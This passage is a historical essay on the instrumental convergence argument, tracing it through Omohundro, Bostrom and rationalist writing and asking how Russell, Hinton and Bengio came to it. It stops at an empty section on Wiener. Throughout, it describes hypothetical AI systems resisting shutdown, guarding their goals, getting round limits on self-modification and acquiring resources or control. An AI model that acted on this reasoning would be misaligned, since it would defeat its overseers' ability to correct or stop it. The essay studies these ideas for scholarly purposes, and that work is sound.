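# Instrumental Convergence Outside Rationalist Writing: Russell, Hinton and Bengio

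## The argument that almost any goal gives a machine reason to survive and gain control

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as survival, resources and control. It matters most in the debate over artificial intelligence because it predicts trouble from machines whose goals look harmless. If it were capable enough, a program that only plays chess would have reason to stop its owner from unplugging it. The claim's standard form comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, writing in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, writing in 2012 and 2014.

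Three of the best-known researchers in AI have made this argument in their own terms. Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the field's standard textbook. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. It is an open question whether Russell, Hinton and Bengio worked the argument out themselves, learned it from the writers who made it famous, or drew on something older. The answer depends partly on what exactly the argument is.

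### Goals, subgoals and four premises

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. A subgoal, or instrumental goal, is something it pursues because it helps to reach another goal. If a woman buys a train ticket to visit her sister in another city, the visit is her final goal and getting the ticket is a subgoal. She would no longer need the ticket if her sister came to her instead. Some subgoals help with so many final goals that an observer can guess them without knowing the final goal. Suppose the woman's neighbour wants to open a bakery and the man upstairs wants to sail round the world. The three have different goals, but more money would help each of them, and each needs to stay healthy.

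The argument about machines carries this observation over to artificial agents. It needs four premises:

1. The system has a goal. Some outcomes count as better than others by its own measure, and it acts to bring the better ones about.
2. It can foresee and plan. Its model of the world is good enough to include its own shutdown among the things that might happen, and to show which actions make a shutdown less likely.
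3. Shutdown, or a lack of control over its surroundings, lowers its chance of success.
4. Nothing in its objective outweighs that loss.

If all four hold, the system has a reason to avoid shutdown and to gain control, whatever its final goal may be. A little algebra shows where each premise does its work. Let V be the value that the system expects, by its own measure, if it keeps running, and V₀ the value it expects if someone switches it off. Suppose that some action would cut the probability of a shutdown by d, and that the action costs c, where c covers time lost from the task, the risk of failure and any penalty that the designers attached to disobedience. A system that maximises expected value takes the action when

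d × (V − V₀) > c.

Without a goal there is no V, and without foresight the system has no estimate of d. The third premise is that V is larger than V₀, and the fourth is that c is too small to reverse the inequality. If a chess program expects to win a thousand more games by staying on and none after a shutdown, it would give up as many as ten games to make the shutdown one percentage point less likely. The content of the goal matters only through the gap between V and V₀, which is why goals involving chess, medicine or paperclips all give a machine the same reason to avoid shutdown.

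The fourth premise is the easiest to overlook. Omohundro (2013) made it explicit in *Rational agents have universal drives*, where a chess robot would turn to killing the person who keeps trying to unplug it because its utility function attaches no negative weight to murder. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists goals for which the argument fails, such as using as few resources as possible. It also describes a case in which the weaker of two AIs with identical goals might destroy itself so that the stronger can act freely. The third premise fails there, since the weaker machine's survival no longer helps achieve the goal. *AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of Omohundro's paper also from LessWrong, raised the broader objection that the general claim needs more assumptions than he supplied.

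### Omohundro's drives

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro set out to refute the idea that AI systems with harmless goals will be harmless. He posted the paper on his website on 30 November 2007, according to its page there, and it appeared the following February in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence. He used "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. When he wrote that a system "wants" to do something, he meant that doing it raises the system's expected utility, which is the average of its utility over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

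Omohundro's argument begins with economics. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his presentation of the paper in Memphis on 3 March 2008, he asked why AI systems built from neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms should behave like the rational agent of an economics textbook. He answered that departures from rationality waste resources. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel without ending up better off by its own standards. Rivals can also exploit it by offering bets that it accepts one by one, though together they guarantee a loss. According to the expected utility theorem, which goes back to John von Neumann's work in the 1940s, an agent without these weaknesses must behave as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function.

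Evolution and markets remove only the weaknesses that competitors happen to exploit. In a talk the year before, published as *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), Omohundro described a bird that attacked its own reflection in a car bumper every day for a month, because nothing in its ancestors' environment had made the habit harmful. A machine able to inspect and rewrite itself could look for every such weakness in advance. He concluded that self-improving systems, whatever their design, will converge on the architecture of a rational economic agent. This is the most ambitious step in his case, and it supports the first premise. Omohundro tried to show that sufficiently advanced machines would end up with a definite goal, which is taken for granted in a shorter version of the argument.

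A system gains from improving itself because a faster algorithm helps it from then on. He thinks barriers against self-modification would not hold for long, because a capable system would treat them as problems to solve, perhaps by building other programs to do what it is not allowed to do itself. A system also gains from stating its goals clearly, because its later versions will modify themselves too, and their goals could otherwise drift.

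A machine also has strong reason to guard its utility function. In Memphis, Omohundro gave the example of an agent that loves books but acquires, through a mutation or a malicious suggestion, the goal of burning them. He allowed three exceptions: a utility function that refers to its own stored contents, one so large that storing parts of it takes more resources than they are worth, and a case he credited to Carl Shulman, in which an agent adopts a taste for retaliation to deter attackers. A machine has a closely related reason to protect whatever measures its success. A chess program whose utility is the number in an internal register can increment the register without playing, while a program whose utility refers to games actually won gains nothing by tampering.

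The argument for self-protection is the shortest. A chess robot that has been switched off plays no more chess, so it would rate outcomes in which that happens very low. In the 2013 version, Omohundro wrote that such a system would harden its hardware, keep redundant copies of its data, defend itself against intrusion and place duplicates of itself in many locations. The last drives are to acquire resources and to waste less of them, since space, time, matter and free energy help with almost any task. A chess robot would benefit from extra computing power and from money for tutors, and nothing in its goal rules out breaking into computers or robbing banks to get them.

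In his 2007 talk, Omohundro had already sorted the drives into efficiency, self-preservation, acquisition and creativity, and insisted that a rational agent would work hard to survive "even if that is not directly built in to it". Many retellings omit his concession that agents can go against a drive if their top-level goals contradict it, though doing so leaves them economically worse off. *The Basic AI Drives* describes default tendencies and closes with how to design systems that avoid them.

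Omohundro later reduced the self-protection argument to one conditional sentence about chess. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he reported that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood it and explained it to friends, whereas some adults at his lectures had stood up, red in the face, to argue. A professor could plausibly construct such a simple argument unaided, so resemblance alone is weak evidence that one author took it from another. The longer argument, which uses the expected utility theorem, is far more distinctive, so resemblance to it would be stronger evidence of borrowing.

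### Bostrom's convergent goals and the paperclips

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) sets out two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. A very capable machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach, calculating decimals of pi, or maximising the number of paperclips in the part of the universe it can reach. The instrumental convergence thesis, which gave the idea its usual name, holds that certain objectives would raise the chance of achieving many different final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Together, the theses imply that a machine's final goal can't be inferred from its intelligence, but that some of its subgoals can be predicted because machines with different final goals would have similar ones.

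Bostrom named five categories of instrumental goals. Self-preservation is one, since an agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more to achieve it by continuing to exist. Goal-content integrity means preserving an agent's present final goals. Bostrom thought this was in a sense more fundamental than survival, since software can copy itself and may have little reason to preserve any particular body. Cognitive enhancement and technological perfection make an agent better at choosing actions and carrying them out. Resource acquisition is useful for much the same reasons. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence without rivals could find it worthwhile to colonise space even if it cared about only one small region, since it could use the extra matter to defend that region. Even the modest goal of making 32 paperclips does not by itself limit the resources a machine would use. After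 making them, it could keep spending resources on checking its count and verifying those checks, as long as it had no better use for them.

Bostrom credited Omohundro with two pioneering papers and said their underlying idea was the same as his own, but he disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner tug, like hunger. People file tax returns to avoid trouble, for example, and would not say they have a drive to do so. Hibbard (2014), a computer scientist, preferred the term "unintended instrumental actions", arguing that a utility maximiser has only one goal and that these actions increase its ability to gain utility.

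Bostrom also disagreed with Omohundro's expectation that self-improving systems would remove their irrationalities whenever they had the resources to do so. He saw no general reason for this, because an agent that never expects to meet a bookmaker who could exploit its incoherent beliefs loses little by keeping them, and may save effort. Bostrom's other qualifications also limit the argument. An agent may change its own goals so that potential partners will trust it, rivals may already hold the resources it wants, and the presence of other powerful agents complicates the reasoning in ways that he said were not fully understood.

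Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these ideas to a general readership. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, describes it as a book-length development of the same five categories. *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), which appeared within months of the book, attributes the idea to Omohundro and describes the book as a review and further development of it, so at least one early reader saw the two authors as developing a single argument. According to the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, Bostrom went on to argue that instrumental convergence gives reason to think that existential catastrophe is the default result of creating a superintelligent machine. That claim is much stronger than the four premises support, and it needs further assumptions about how powerful the machine is and how badly its goal fits human interests.

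The paperclip machine came to symbolize the book's argument. Bostrom has explained that an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible would soon realize that it would do better without people, who might switch it off and whose bodies contain atoms it could turn into paperclips. He offered this as an illustration, not a prediction. The example combines both theses, since the machine has an absurd goal but the usual subgoals.

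Omohundro and Bostrom both wrote of acquiring resources and fending off threats, but neither listed "control" as a heading. According to *The Veto Variable*, later writers on power-seeking added optionality, which means reaching positions from which more future goals remain achievable.

### Rationalist writing, and Yudkowsky before 2008

Rationalist writing here means the work on AI risk by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contributors to the LessWrong website, and authors closely tied to them. Yudkowsky co-founded the institute in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The label comes from the community's interest in reasoning well and is unrelated to the rationalism of Descartes or Leibniz. Bostrom held a post at Oxford and published in academic journals, but he belongs in this group because *The Superintelligent Will* quotes Yudkowsky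 at length on the error of reading human desires into alien minds, and its acknowledgements include Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute.

Yudkowsky had touched on the subject well before Omohundro's paper. In 2001 the institute published his *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a long study of how to design a benevolent AI, which analyses how AI and human psychology are likely to differ. In March 2003 he mentioned a paperclip maximiser in a post to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology, and Bostrom used the same example in a paper that year. A book chapter that Yudkowsky drafted in 2006 and published in 2008 contains his best-known line on the matter, roughly that an AI could find another use for people's atoms without loving or hating them.

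The conclusion about resources was thus circulating among these writers before 2008. But the LessWrong Wiki, the movement's own reference work, credits an outsider with deriving the drives one by one from expected utility. It names Omohundro as the first to explore the idea and Bostrom as a later defender. A volunteer wiki is poor evidence of what people said on mailing lists years earlier, but any bias among its editors would probably favour Yudkowsky.

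Even Omohundro's standard statement of the argument has a mixed origin, since its reasoning comes from microeconomics and its first audiences came partly from the rationalist circle. He took his doctorate in physics at Berkeley, taught computer science at the University of Illinois, and worked on programming languages and machine learning before founding a company to study self-improving AI. In his 2007 talk he cited the economists and decision theorists von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, Anscombe, and Aumann. But he gave that talk at the Singularity Summit, which the Singularity Institute had convened, as Bailey (2007) reported in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* He sat on the institute's advisory board, referred in the talk to Yudkowsky's speech at the summit, and in Memphis thanked Shulman, later a researcher at the institute, for comments that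 had led to additions to the paper.

### Two neighbouring claims

Critics and supporters often confuse the argument with the claim that machines will have a survival instinct. Animals value their lives directly because evolution selected those that did. Bostrom argued that an artificial agent might place no final value on its own existence and still have reason to protect it, as long as existing helped it achieve something else. An instinct would persist even when survival was useless, whereas a subgoal would disappear once the task was done or another machine could do it equally well. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) stresses that Omohundro argued from microeconomic theory and did not speculate about machine psychology, so nobody needs to program the tendency in. Behaviour that avoids shutdown, replacement or alteration can also have other causes, and observing it in a system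 does not show which cause produced it.

The second confusion is to think the argument says that intelligence brings a wish to dominate. The orthogonality thesis contradicts this, since it holds that a mind of any ability can have any goal, including a submissive one. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) connects the thesis to David Hume's view that reason serves the passions and cannot produce them, and concludes that a clever machine will not discover benevolence on its own either. On this account, a machine would seek control as a means to its goal, just as the woman bought her ticket. The objection that computers have no evolved lust for power therefore does not refute any of the four premises. An effective objection has to show that a real system lacks a goal in the relevant sense, cannot plan, would lose little by being shut down, or has something in its objective that outweighs that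 loss.

### The statements in order of date

- By 2003: Marvin Minsky's suggestion that a machine set to prove a famous theorem might take over the Earth's resources to build computers, which Russell and Peter Norvig report in their textbook.
- 2001 to 2006: Yudkowsky's early writings, including the paperclip post of March 2003.
- September 2007 and February 2008: Omohundro's Summit talk and *The Basic AI Drives*.
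- 2012 and 2014: Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* and *Superintelligence*.
- 2014 to 2019: Russell's versions, among them the robot that cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead, up to his book *Human Compatible*.
- From 2023: Hinton's public warnings that AI systems will adopt control as a subgoal.
- From 2023: Bengio's essays and papers on self-preservation in AI systems.

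## Three accounts of how researchers outside the rationalist movement came to the argument

Omohundro published his version of the argument about six years before Russell's first versions and fifteen years before Hinton and Bengio began to warn the public. That order fits three accounts. In the first, separate derivation, Russell, Hinton and Bengio worked the argument out without having met an earlier statement of it. In the second, diffusion, it spread to them from rationalist writing through reading, conversation or institutions. In the third, a common source, they and the rationalists both took it from an older text or story.

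Nobody appears to have defended any of these accounts in print for instrumental convergence in particular. Critics of the AI safety movement have come closest, with claims about how fear of AI spread in general. The best support for separate derivation comes from the sociology of science, and the best support for a common source comes from essays on religion and technology. More than one account can be true, since one researcher may have borrowed an argument that another worked out alone, or may have heard the conclusion from a colleague but reached the reasoning independently.

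### Degrees of independence

A schoolgirl who notices that the angles of every triangle she draws add up to 180 degrees, and proves it without having heard of the theorem, has derived it separately. A classmate who hears the result from a teacher and then finds his own proof has re-derived it after contact. A third pupil who copies the teacher's proof next to a differently shaped triangle has only restated it. Likewise, changing the example in an argument, say from a robot that plays chess to one that fetches coffee, is in itself only restatement.

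These grades matter because people often cite the agreement of eminent researchers as evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a competent researcher who thinks the matter through alone will accept the argument with probability 0.6 if it is sound and 0.3 if it is not. One acceptance then doubles the odds that the argument is sound, and three independent acceptances multiply them by eight. If two of the three researchers accepted it on the first one's word, the odds only double. Re-derivation after contact falls between these cases, because the researcher has checked the steps but knew the conclusion in advance.

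Citations are the most obvious evidence of contact. A citation of Bostrom shows that the researcher had come across him before the article went to press, but not that the researcher learned the argument from him. The researcher may have worked it out alone and later found that Bostrom had it first, or may have added the reference because a reviewer asked for it. To rule out separate derivation, a historian needs evidence that the researcher had encountered a text or person that put the argument forward before the researcher first stated it.

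A missing citation proves much less, because interviews, lectures and newspaper articles rarely carry references, and people pick up arguments in conversation and forget where they heard them. People also stop crediting anyone for an idea once it is common knowledge in their field.

*The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) shows how historians can use citations to trace influence in a field with many written sources. It treats a 2006 paper by Walker as directly influenced by the roboticist Hans Moravec, the philosopher John Searle and Alan Turing, because the paper cites all three. It also examines acknowledgements. In a 2011 essay by Tomasik, six of the seven references were to people from the transhumanist and effective altruist communities, and both people Tomasik thanked were from those communities too. (Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human beings, and effective altruists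 try to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time.) Unusual vocabulary can also be evidence of contact, even in a text without references. A search for "mindcrime", Bostrom's word for wrongs done to conscious minds inside a computer, together with his name found 33 items, at least half of which appeared to come from writers linked to effective altruism.

### Separate derivation

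The case for separate derivation is that the argument requires little beyond the ideas of goals, plans and subgoals. AI researchers have written programs that break a task into subgoals since the early decades of the field. If such a program can also represent its own shutdown as a possible event, it is a short step to the conclusion that avoiding shutdown would help it reach its goal. Russell came to the question from the study of rational decision-making, while Hinton and Bengio came from neural networks, a rival tradition. It would be rather surprising if only one small circle of writers had ever made the argument.

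The history of science offers many precedents for independent discovery. Robert Merton (1963), a sociologist at Columbia University, wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that there were thousands of cases in which scientists had independently made similar discoveries, sometimes at almost the same moment and sometimes years apart. He called these cases "multiples". William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed about 150 of them in 1922. Merton remarked that the idea of multiple discovery was itself a multiple, since Macaulay, Comte, Engels and Einstein were among the many writers who had come upon it.

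Merton thought that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators have turned their attention to the problem, whether because society needs an answer or because the science itself has led them there. In an earlier paper, which *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes, he went further and proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". On this view, discoveries with only one discoverer are the ones that need explaining. The historian John Hedley Brooke sets out one of Merton's more plausible grounds for it, that scientists would not worry so much about priority unless they expected a rival to get there soon. Wallace, for example, would have arrived at natural selection first if Darwin had not.

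*Final Multiple Discovery* (2026) reports critics' objections that this picture neglects the education, focus and passion of particular people, fits some discoveries much better than others, and does not account for those that only one person ever made. These objections apply less to an argument that a child can follow than to general relativity, for example. But they do apply to the longer version of Omohundro's argument, which relies on the expected utility theorem, something few people would arrive at by accident.

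Merton's two conditions can be applied to the short version of the argument. The knowledge was available long before 2008, since von Neumann's work on expected utility dates from the 1940s. Attention was missing, because until the 2010s few people in AI spent time on what a machine far more capable than any in existence would do. That changed for much of the field after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so a burst of independent discoveries in 2023 would be unsurprising under Merton's theory.

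The same burst of attention that set researchers looking for an answer also brought them the existing one, which weakens the case for independent rediscovery. Merton explained rediscovery by supposing that the scientific community had failed to notice the original work. This is plausible for the first years after Omohundro's paper, which appeared in the proceedings of a new conference on a subject that most AI researchers regarded as fringe. It is much less plausible after 2014, when *Superintelligence* reached a general readership. A researcher who stated the argument in 2023 could still have worked it out alone earlier, but we would need some evidence of when.

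Two of Merton's own qualifications also make the researchers' agreement weaker evidence that the argument is true. He noted that discoveries are inevitable only under certain conditions, which nobody had properly identified because historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many others tried and failed. A list of Russell, Hinton and Bengio has the same bias, because they were included for having accepted the argument. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has been dismissive of such fears. Merton also mentioned that scientists have sometimes arrived independently at errors. Researchers who learned the same decision theory could all overestimate how closely real machines resemble the agents in it, and the factor of eight would then overstate the value of their agreement as evidence.

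Scientists' own recollections also need some care. Merton argued that science rewards originality but also expects modesty, so scientists feel pressure both to claim an idea and to play down their interest in having had it first. He suggested that when a biography says a scientist cared little about priority, there is a fair chance it will describe a priority dispute a few pages later. Harvey Cushing, for example, described the surgeon W. S. Halsted as indifferent to such matters. About twenty pages after quoting that remark, a book on Halsted prints a letter in which he claimed to have anticipated another man's work on cocaine anaesthesia by five or six years. Merton attributed such contradictions more to distorted memory than to dishonesty. A researcher who sincerely remembers thinking of instrumental convergence unaided may be right, but neither that memory nor a habit of generously crediting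 others is enough to settle the matter.

### Diffusion

For two decades, people worried about superintelligent machines have built organisations, websites and funds that could spread their ideas. In *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe the result as an "epistemic community", a group with common values and common methods of producing knowledge. They examined four sites where it develops and transmits its ideas: web forums and careers advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. In their introduction, they imagine a student who reads *Superintelligence* in a campus society, takes a job building language models and spends her evenings on safety papers from the community's forums. Funding also helps the ideas spread. In 2022 the Future Fund of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, committed large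 sums to effective altruist and longtermist causes before FTX went bankrupt. Longtermists hold that improving the distant future is a key moral priority. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the community's members have spread so widely through technology companies, universities and policy organisations that their ideas will keep reaching the wider debate.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), a self-described ethnography, reports close-knit networks, shared jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation. Such a community could spread an argument quickly without leaving many formal citations, but its close ties wouldn't guarantee that the argument reached outsiders. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers who built an intellectual ecosystem outside the universities and may have lost some of academia's strengths by doing so. Russell,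 Hinton and Bengio all made their careers in universities, so the relevant channels are those that connected the two groups, such as textbooks, advisory boards, conferences, students and grants.

Ahmed and colleagues set out to explain how a community develops and maintains itself, and they trace the origins of the ideas of effective altruism, existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential) and AI safety as a whole. In a sentence quoted in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), they describe AI safety practitioners as people generally interested in preventing "catastrophic long-term events" caused by machine learning. Someone can share that interest while fearing only what terrorists or governments will do with AI, and have no opinion on whether a machine would resist being switched off. The study is therefore good evidence that channels existed, but it doesn't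 establish whether instrumental convergence reached any particular scientist through them.

Other histories of the field have the same gap. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the AI safety paradigm to philosophers such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and says that the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned their concerns into a technical programme. That paper's five problems were harmful side effects, gaming the reward, supervising systems too complex to check in full, safe exploration, and situations unlike those in the training data. The list doesn't include self-preservation or the pursuit of control, so a machine-learning researcher could have entered the field by this route without meeting the argument. Some insiders agree with the critics about the field's origins. A member of the Effective Altruism Forum who writes as guneyulasturker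 states that AI safety emerged from that community. The dates rule this out for the argument itself, because effective altruism took its name only around 2011, three years after Omohundro's paper.

#### Gebru and Torres

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, make the most sweeping claims about the spread of AI-risk ideas. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which they regard as overlapping parts of one movement. Extropianism was the first organised form of transhumanism. Singularitarians expect machines to improve themselves explosively, and cosmists look forward to remaking the universe with technology.

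Their 2024 paper is about why companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence, a system with broad abilities at or beyond the human level. According to DAIR's introduction to the paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the reason is a set of values with roots in Anglo-American eugenics. In *TESCREAL*, a later summary, Torres writes that the movement began in the early 1990s and became very influential in Silicon Valley in about 2015. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, highlights the paper's objection to systems whose applications nobody has defined. Globaia, which has published a simplified guide to the paper's terms, cautions that many people who work on AI are unaware of their proximity to these ideologies. All of this concerns the motives behind a commercial race, and none of it explains how Hinton came to think that a machine would adopt control as a subgoal.

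Gebru and Torres came closer to that question in a 2023 public conversation, which Truthdig published as *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* Gebru said that Hinton and Bengio had not belonged to the bundle, and that deep-learning researchers merged with it when they joined forces with companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI. She connected Hinton to it through Ilya Sutskever, his former student and a co-founder of OpenAI. She connected Bengio to it through the physicist Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Bengio had talked to Tegmark, she said, and "all of a sudden, he's in full-blown Doomer mode". Torres remembered members of the movement asking one another for years how to convince people like Hinton and Bengio, and finding it a huge struggle to do so.

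This testimony comes from two people who knew the milieu, and it names particular people through whom the argument may have spread. Gebru had talked with Bengio over a long period, and his brother had been her manager. The testimony establishes that longtermists wanted to persuade Hinton and Bengio, and that Bengio had at least one conversation with an advocate. It doesn't include what Tegmark told Bengio, or whether Sutskever persuaded Hinton, his former teacher, or the reverse. It also concerns the danger of extinction as a whole. Gebru made a more specific observation in May 2023, reported in People of Color in Tech's *Tech Elite's AI Ideologies Have Racist Foundations, Say AI Ethicists* (2023), that Bengio had written about "rogue AI" and prominently cited Bostrom. This is the closest thing to a published claim that the argument spread to one of the three researchers. It shows that Bengio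 knew Bostrom's work by May 2023, but not how independently he reached his own argument.

Another of Gebru's stories shows how easily people can pick up the concern without the argument. More than ten years earlier, an acquaintance who had been to an effective altruism conference told her that AI was the most important thing to work on. The acquaintance reasoned that even a tiny chance of a superintelligent machine wanting to destroy humanity would outweigh everything else, given how many people could live in the future. That reasoning was about the stakes, and the acquaintance took for granted that a machine might want to destroy humanity. Instrumental convergence is an attempt to explain why it would.

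In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Ozy Brennan questions whether the label is informative. Torres and Gebru apply it both to Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, and to the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI development to go faster. Since the label covers people with opposing views on AI, it is a poor guide to whether someone accepts instrumental convergence.

#### From the fringe into machine learning

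One researcher who was entering machine learning in those years has described how the argument reached the field. Russell raised the danger on a panel at a major AI conference in 2013, the year before *Superintelligence* came out, and in April 2014 he published a newspaper article about it with Stephen Hawking and Tegmark. This made little difference to the people around the young researcher, who dismissed Russell as a representative of "good old-fashioned AI", meaning the approaches that preceded machine learning, which had been gaining ground since the 1990s. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun played the danger down when journalists asked, and Andrew Ng, another leader of the field, compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. By 2016 *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and a first safety workshop at a leading machine-learning conference had made the subject respectable. When strangers at conferences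 heard that the researcher worked on keeping AI from killing everyone, they would say it sounded cool and move on to their own work on computer vision.

One memoir is limited evidence, and its author was already convinced. Still, it suggests that from about 2014 a prominent machine-learning researcher would have had trouble avoiding the general claim that advanced AI might escape control. It also shows a long delay between hearing the claim and believing it. Simple diffusion explains why the argument was available to Hinton and Bengio, but not why they accepted it in 2023 after hearing it and setting it aside for years. According to the memoir, large language models finally persuaded the field by making the old worries look practical. A researcher who changes his mind in such circumstances may well go back over the reasoning for himself, which would be re-derivation after contact.

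### A common source

According to the common-source account, rationalists and researchers outside the movement both took the argument from older ideas about machines turning on their makers. Turing had speculated about machines taking control, and Russell's own textbook includes Minsky's example of a theorem-proving machine that seizes the Earth's resources. Science fiction had made the computer that resists being switched off familiar to almost everyone who later wrote on the subject, both on the Extropians mailing list and in university departments. Shared sources would explain the two groups' agreement without contact between them or coincidence.

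No published work seems to argue this for instrumental convergence. Ruby Thelot makes a related claim about the whole story of AI doom in *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay on the Social Science Research Council's website. Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted a period of upheaval followed by a paradise in which intelligent machines improve the world. Drawing on Robert Geraci's study of "apocalyptic AI", Thelot finds the same sequence in Judeo-Christian accounts of the end of the world. Thelot concludes that warnings about AI deserve less attention from policymakers and are more interesting as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

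The story's resemblance to religious apocalypse may help explain why it grips people, but it is a weak explanation of the argument. The Book of Revelation has no equivalent of a chess program that would win fewer games on average if it were unplugged. The policy conclusion doesn't follow from the resemblance either. An engineer may worry about a bridge because of a childhood nightmare, but finding out whether the bridge is safe still requires inspecting it.

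It is also hard to tell a common source from separate derivation, because nobody thinks in isolation. Merton called the scientist who works wholly alone a figment, and thought that distant researchers make the same discovery because the same social and intellectual forces act on them. All the writers discussed here learned about goals and rational choice from overlapping literatures. The useful test is whether the older source already contained the argument. Someone who learned about expected utility from a textbook and worked out the argument unaided has derived it separately, whereas someone who read Minsky's example in a textbook has already met the argument, or at least a good part of it.

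### What each account implies about the evidence

A historian should expect to find different evidence under each account. Diffusion has two rows in the table because researchers who encounter the argument can either re-derive it or restate it.

| Account | Dates | Citations | Wording | Premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate derivation | First statement comes before any contact with an earlier one | None to earlier versions at first, though some may appear later | The terms of the researcher's own subfield | A route of the researcher's own, possibly with different premises |
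| Diffusion with re-derivation | Contact comes first, perhaps by years | Credit for the conclusion or the problem | Borrowed and original terms together | A familiar conclusion with new reasoning, such as a mathematical model |
| Diffusion with restatement | Contact comes first | Credit, or none in informal settings | Borrowed terms, examples or lists | The same premises, including unusual ones |
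| Common source | An older text is available to both groups | Both cite it, or one reports it in print | Images from the older text | The older version's premises, without Omohundro's or Bostrom's additions |

Dates give the clearest test, but they can only rule out separate derivation. If records show that a researcher read Omohundro or Bostrom before first stating the argument, the researcher didn't derive it separately. A lack of such records doesn't establish separate derivation, particularly after 2014. The clustering of Hinton's and Bengio's warnings in 2023 doesn't help either, because Merton's theory and diffusion would both predict it.

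The more unusual a researcher's wording, the better it shows where they came across the argument. "Subgoal" has been an ordinary term in AI planning for decades, so a researcher who uses it may have learned it anywhere. "Instrumental convergence" is Bostrom's phrase, and someone who uses it has encountered his work or that of his readers. The paperclip machine was equally distinctive in 2003, but newspapers had made it familiar by 2023, and a speaker who mentions it may not have read *Superintelligence*.

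Premises need similar treatment. Editors of ancient texts work out which manuscript was copied from which by looking for shared mistakes, because two scribes are unlikely to make the same unusual mistake separately. Arguments for instrumental convergence contain few unusual mistakes. The easiest one to make is forgetting that something in the machine's objective might outweigh its interest in survival, and several people could forget that on their own. Bostrom's five categories in his order, or Omohundro's step from exploitable preferences to a utility function, would be much better evidence of borrowing. A version based on how neural networks learn, or one that includes a theorem about when a machine will let itself be switched off, contains work that its author cannot have taken from either of them.

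In films, the machine usually resists shutdown because it is afraid or hates its makers, whereas in Omohundro's argument it resists because it can't play chess once it is off. A researcher who describes a machine that simply wants to live may therefore have been influenced more by films than by any paper. An older text could be the common source only if its machine protects itself or takes control in order to achieve some further goal.

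## Versions of the argument from before 2008

By that standard, most of the famous early warnings about machines are weak candidates. They predicted that machines would take control, or that people would be unable to stop them, but few explained why a machine with an ordinary goal would seek control or resist shutdown. The full argument requires that the machine have a goal and foresight, that shutdown or lack of control would set back its goal, and that nothing outweigh that loss. An author can state one or two of these premises without noticing what they imply.

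### Butler and Turing

In 1863 Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, published "Darwin among the Machines". He thought that people were steadily giving machines more power and a greater ability to regulate themselves, that machines would eventually hold "the real supremacy over the world", and that people should destroy them all while they could. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early ideas that Luke Muehlhauser posted on LessWrong under his screen name, begins with Butler. Butler expected machines to rise over ages, as a species does, and his argument doesn't require them to have goals.

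Alan Turing took up the idea in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*. He said that once machine thinking had started, it would probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers". Machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another. He therefore thought people should expect machines to take control at some stage, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

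With "therefore", Turing inferred control directly from superior ability, although the abler party does not always end up in charge. He gave the machines no goal and did not suggest that control would help them achieve one. His remark about death describes a natural advantage of machines, which can go on learning when a human thinker would have died, though it sounds like a reference to self-preservation. Omohundro's chess robot, by contrast, has to work to stay in operation. In another broadcast of the same year, Turing imagined people keeping machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. He thought that humanity would feel humbled even so, and he did not mention that the machines might interfere with the switch.

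Others also predicted that machines would take control, but for different reasons. Muehlhauser's timeline quotes a writer named Cade, who argued in 1966 that rival nations would each have to hand their major decisions to an intelligent machine or be dominated by a nation that had. Cade's machines gain control because governments give it to them, so a prediction that machines will take control doesn't show that its author had instrumental convergence in mind.

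### Wiener's bottle factory

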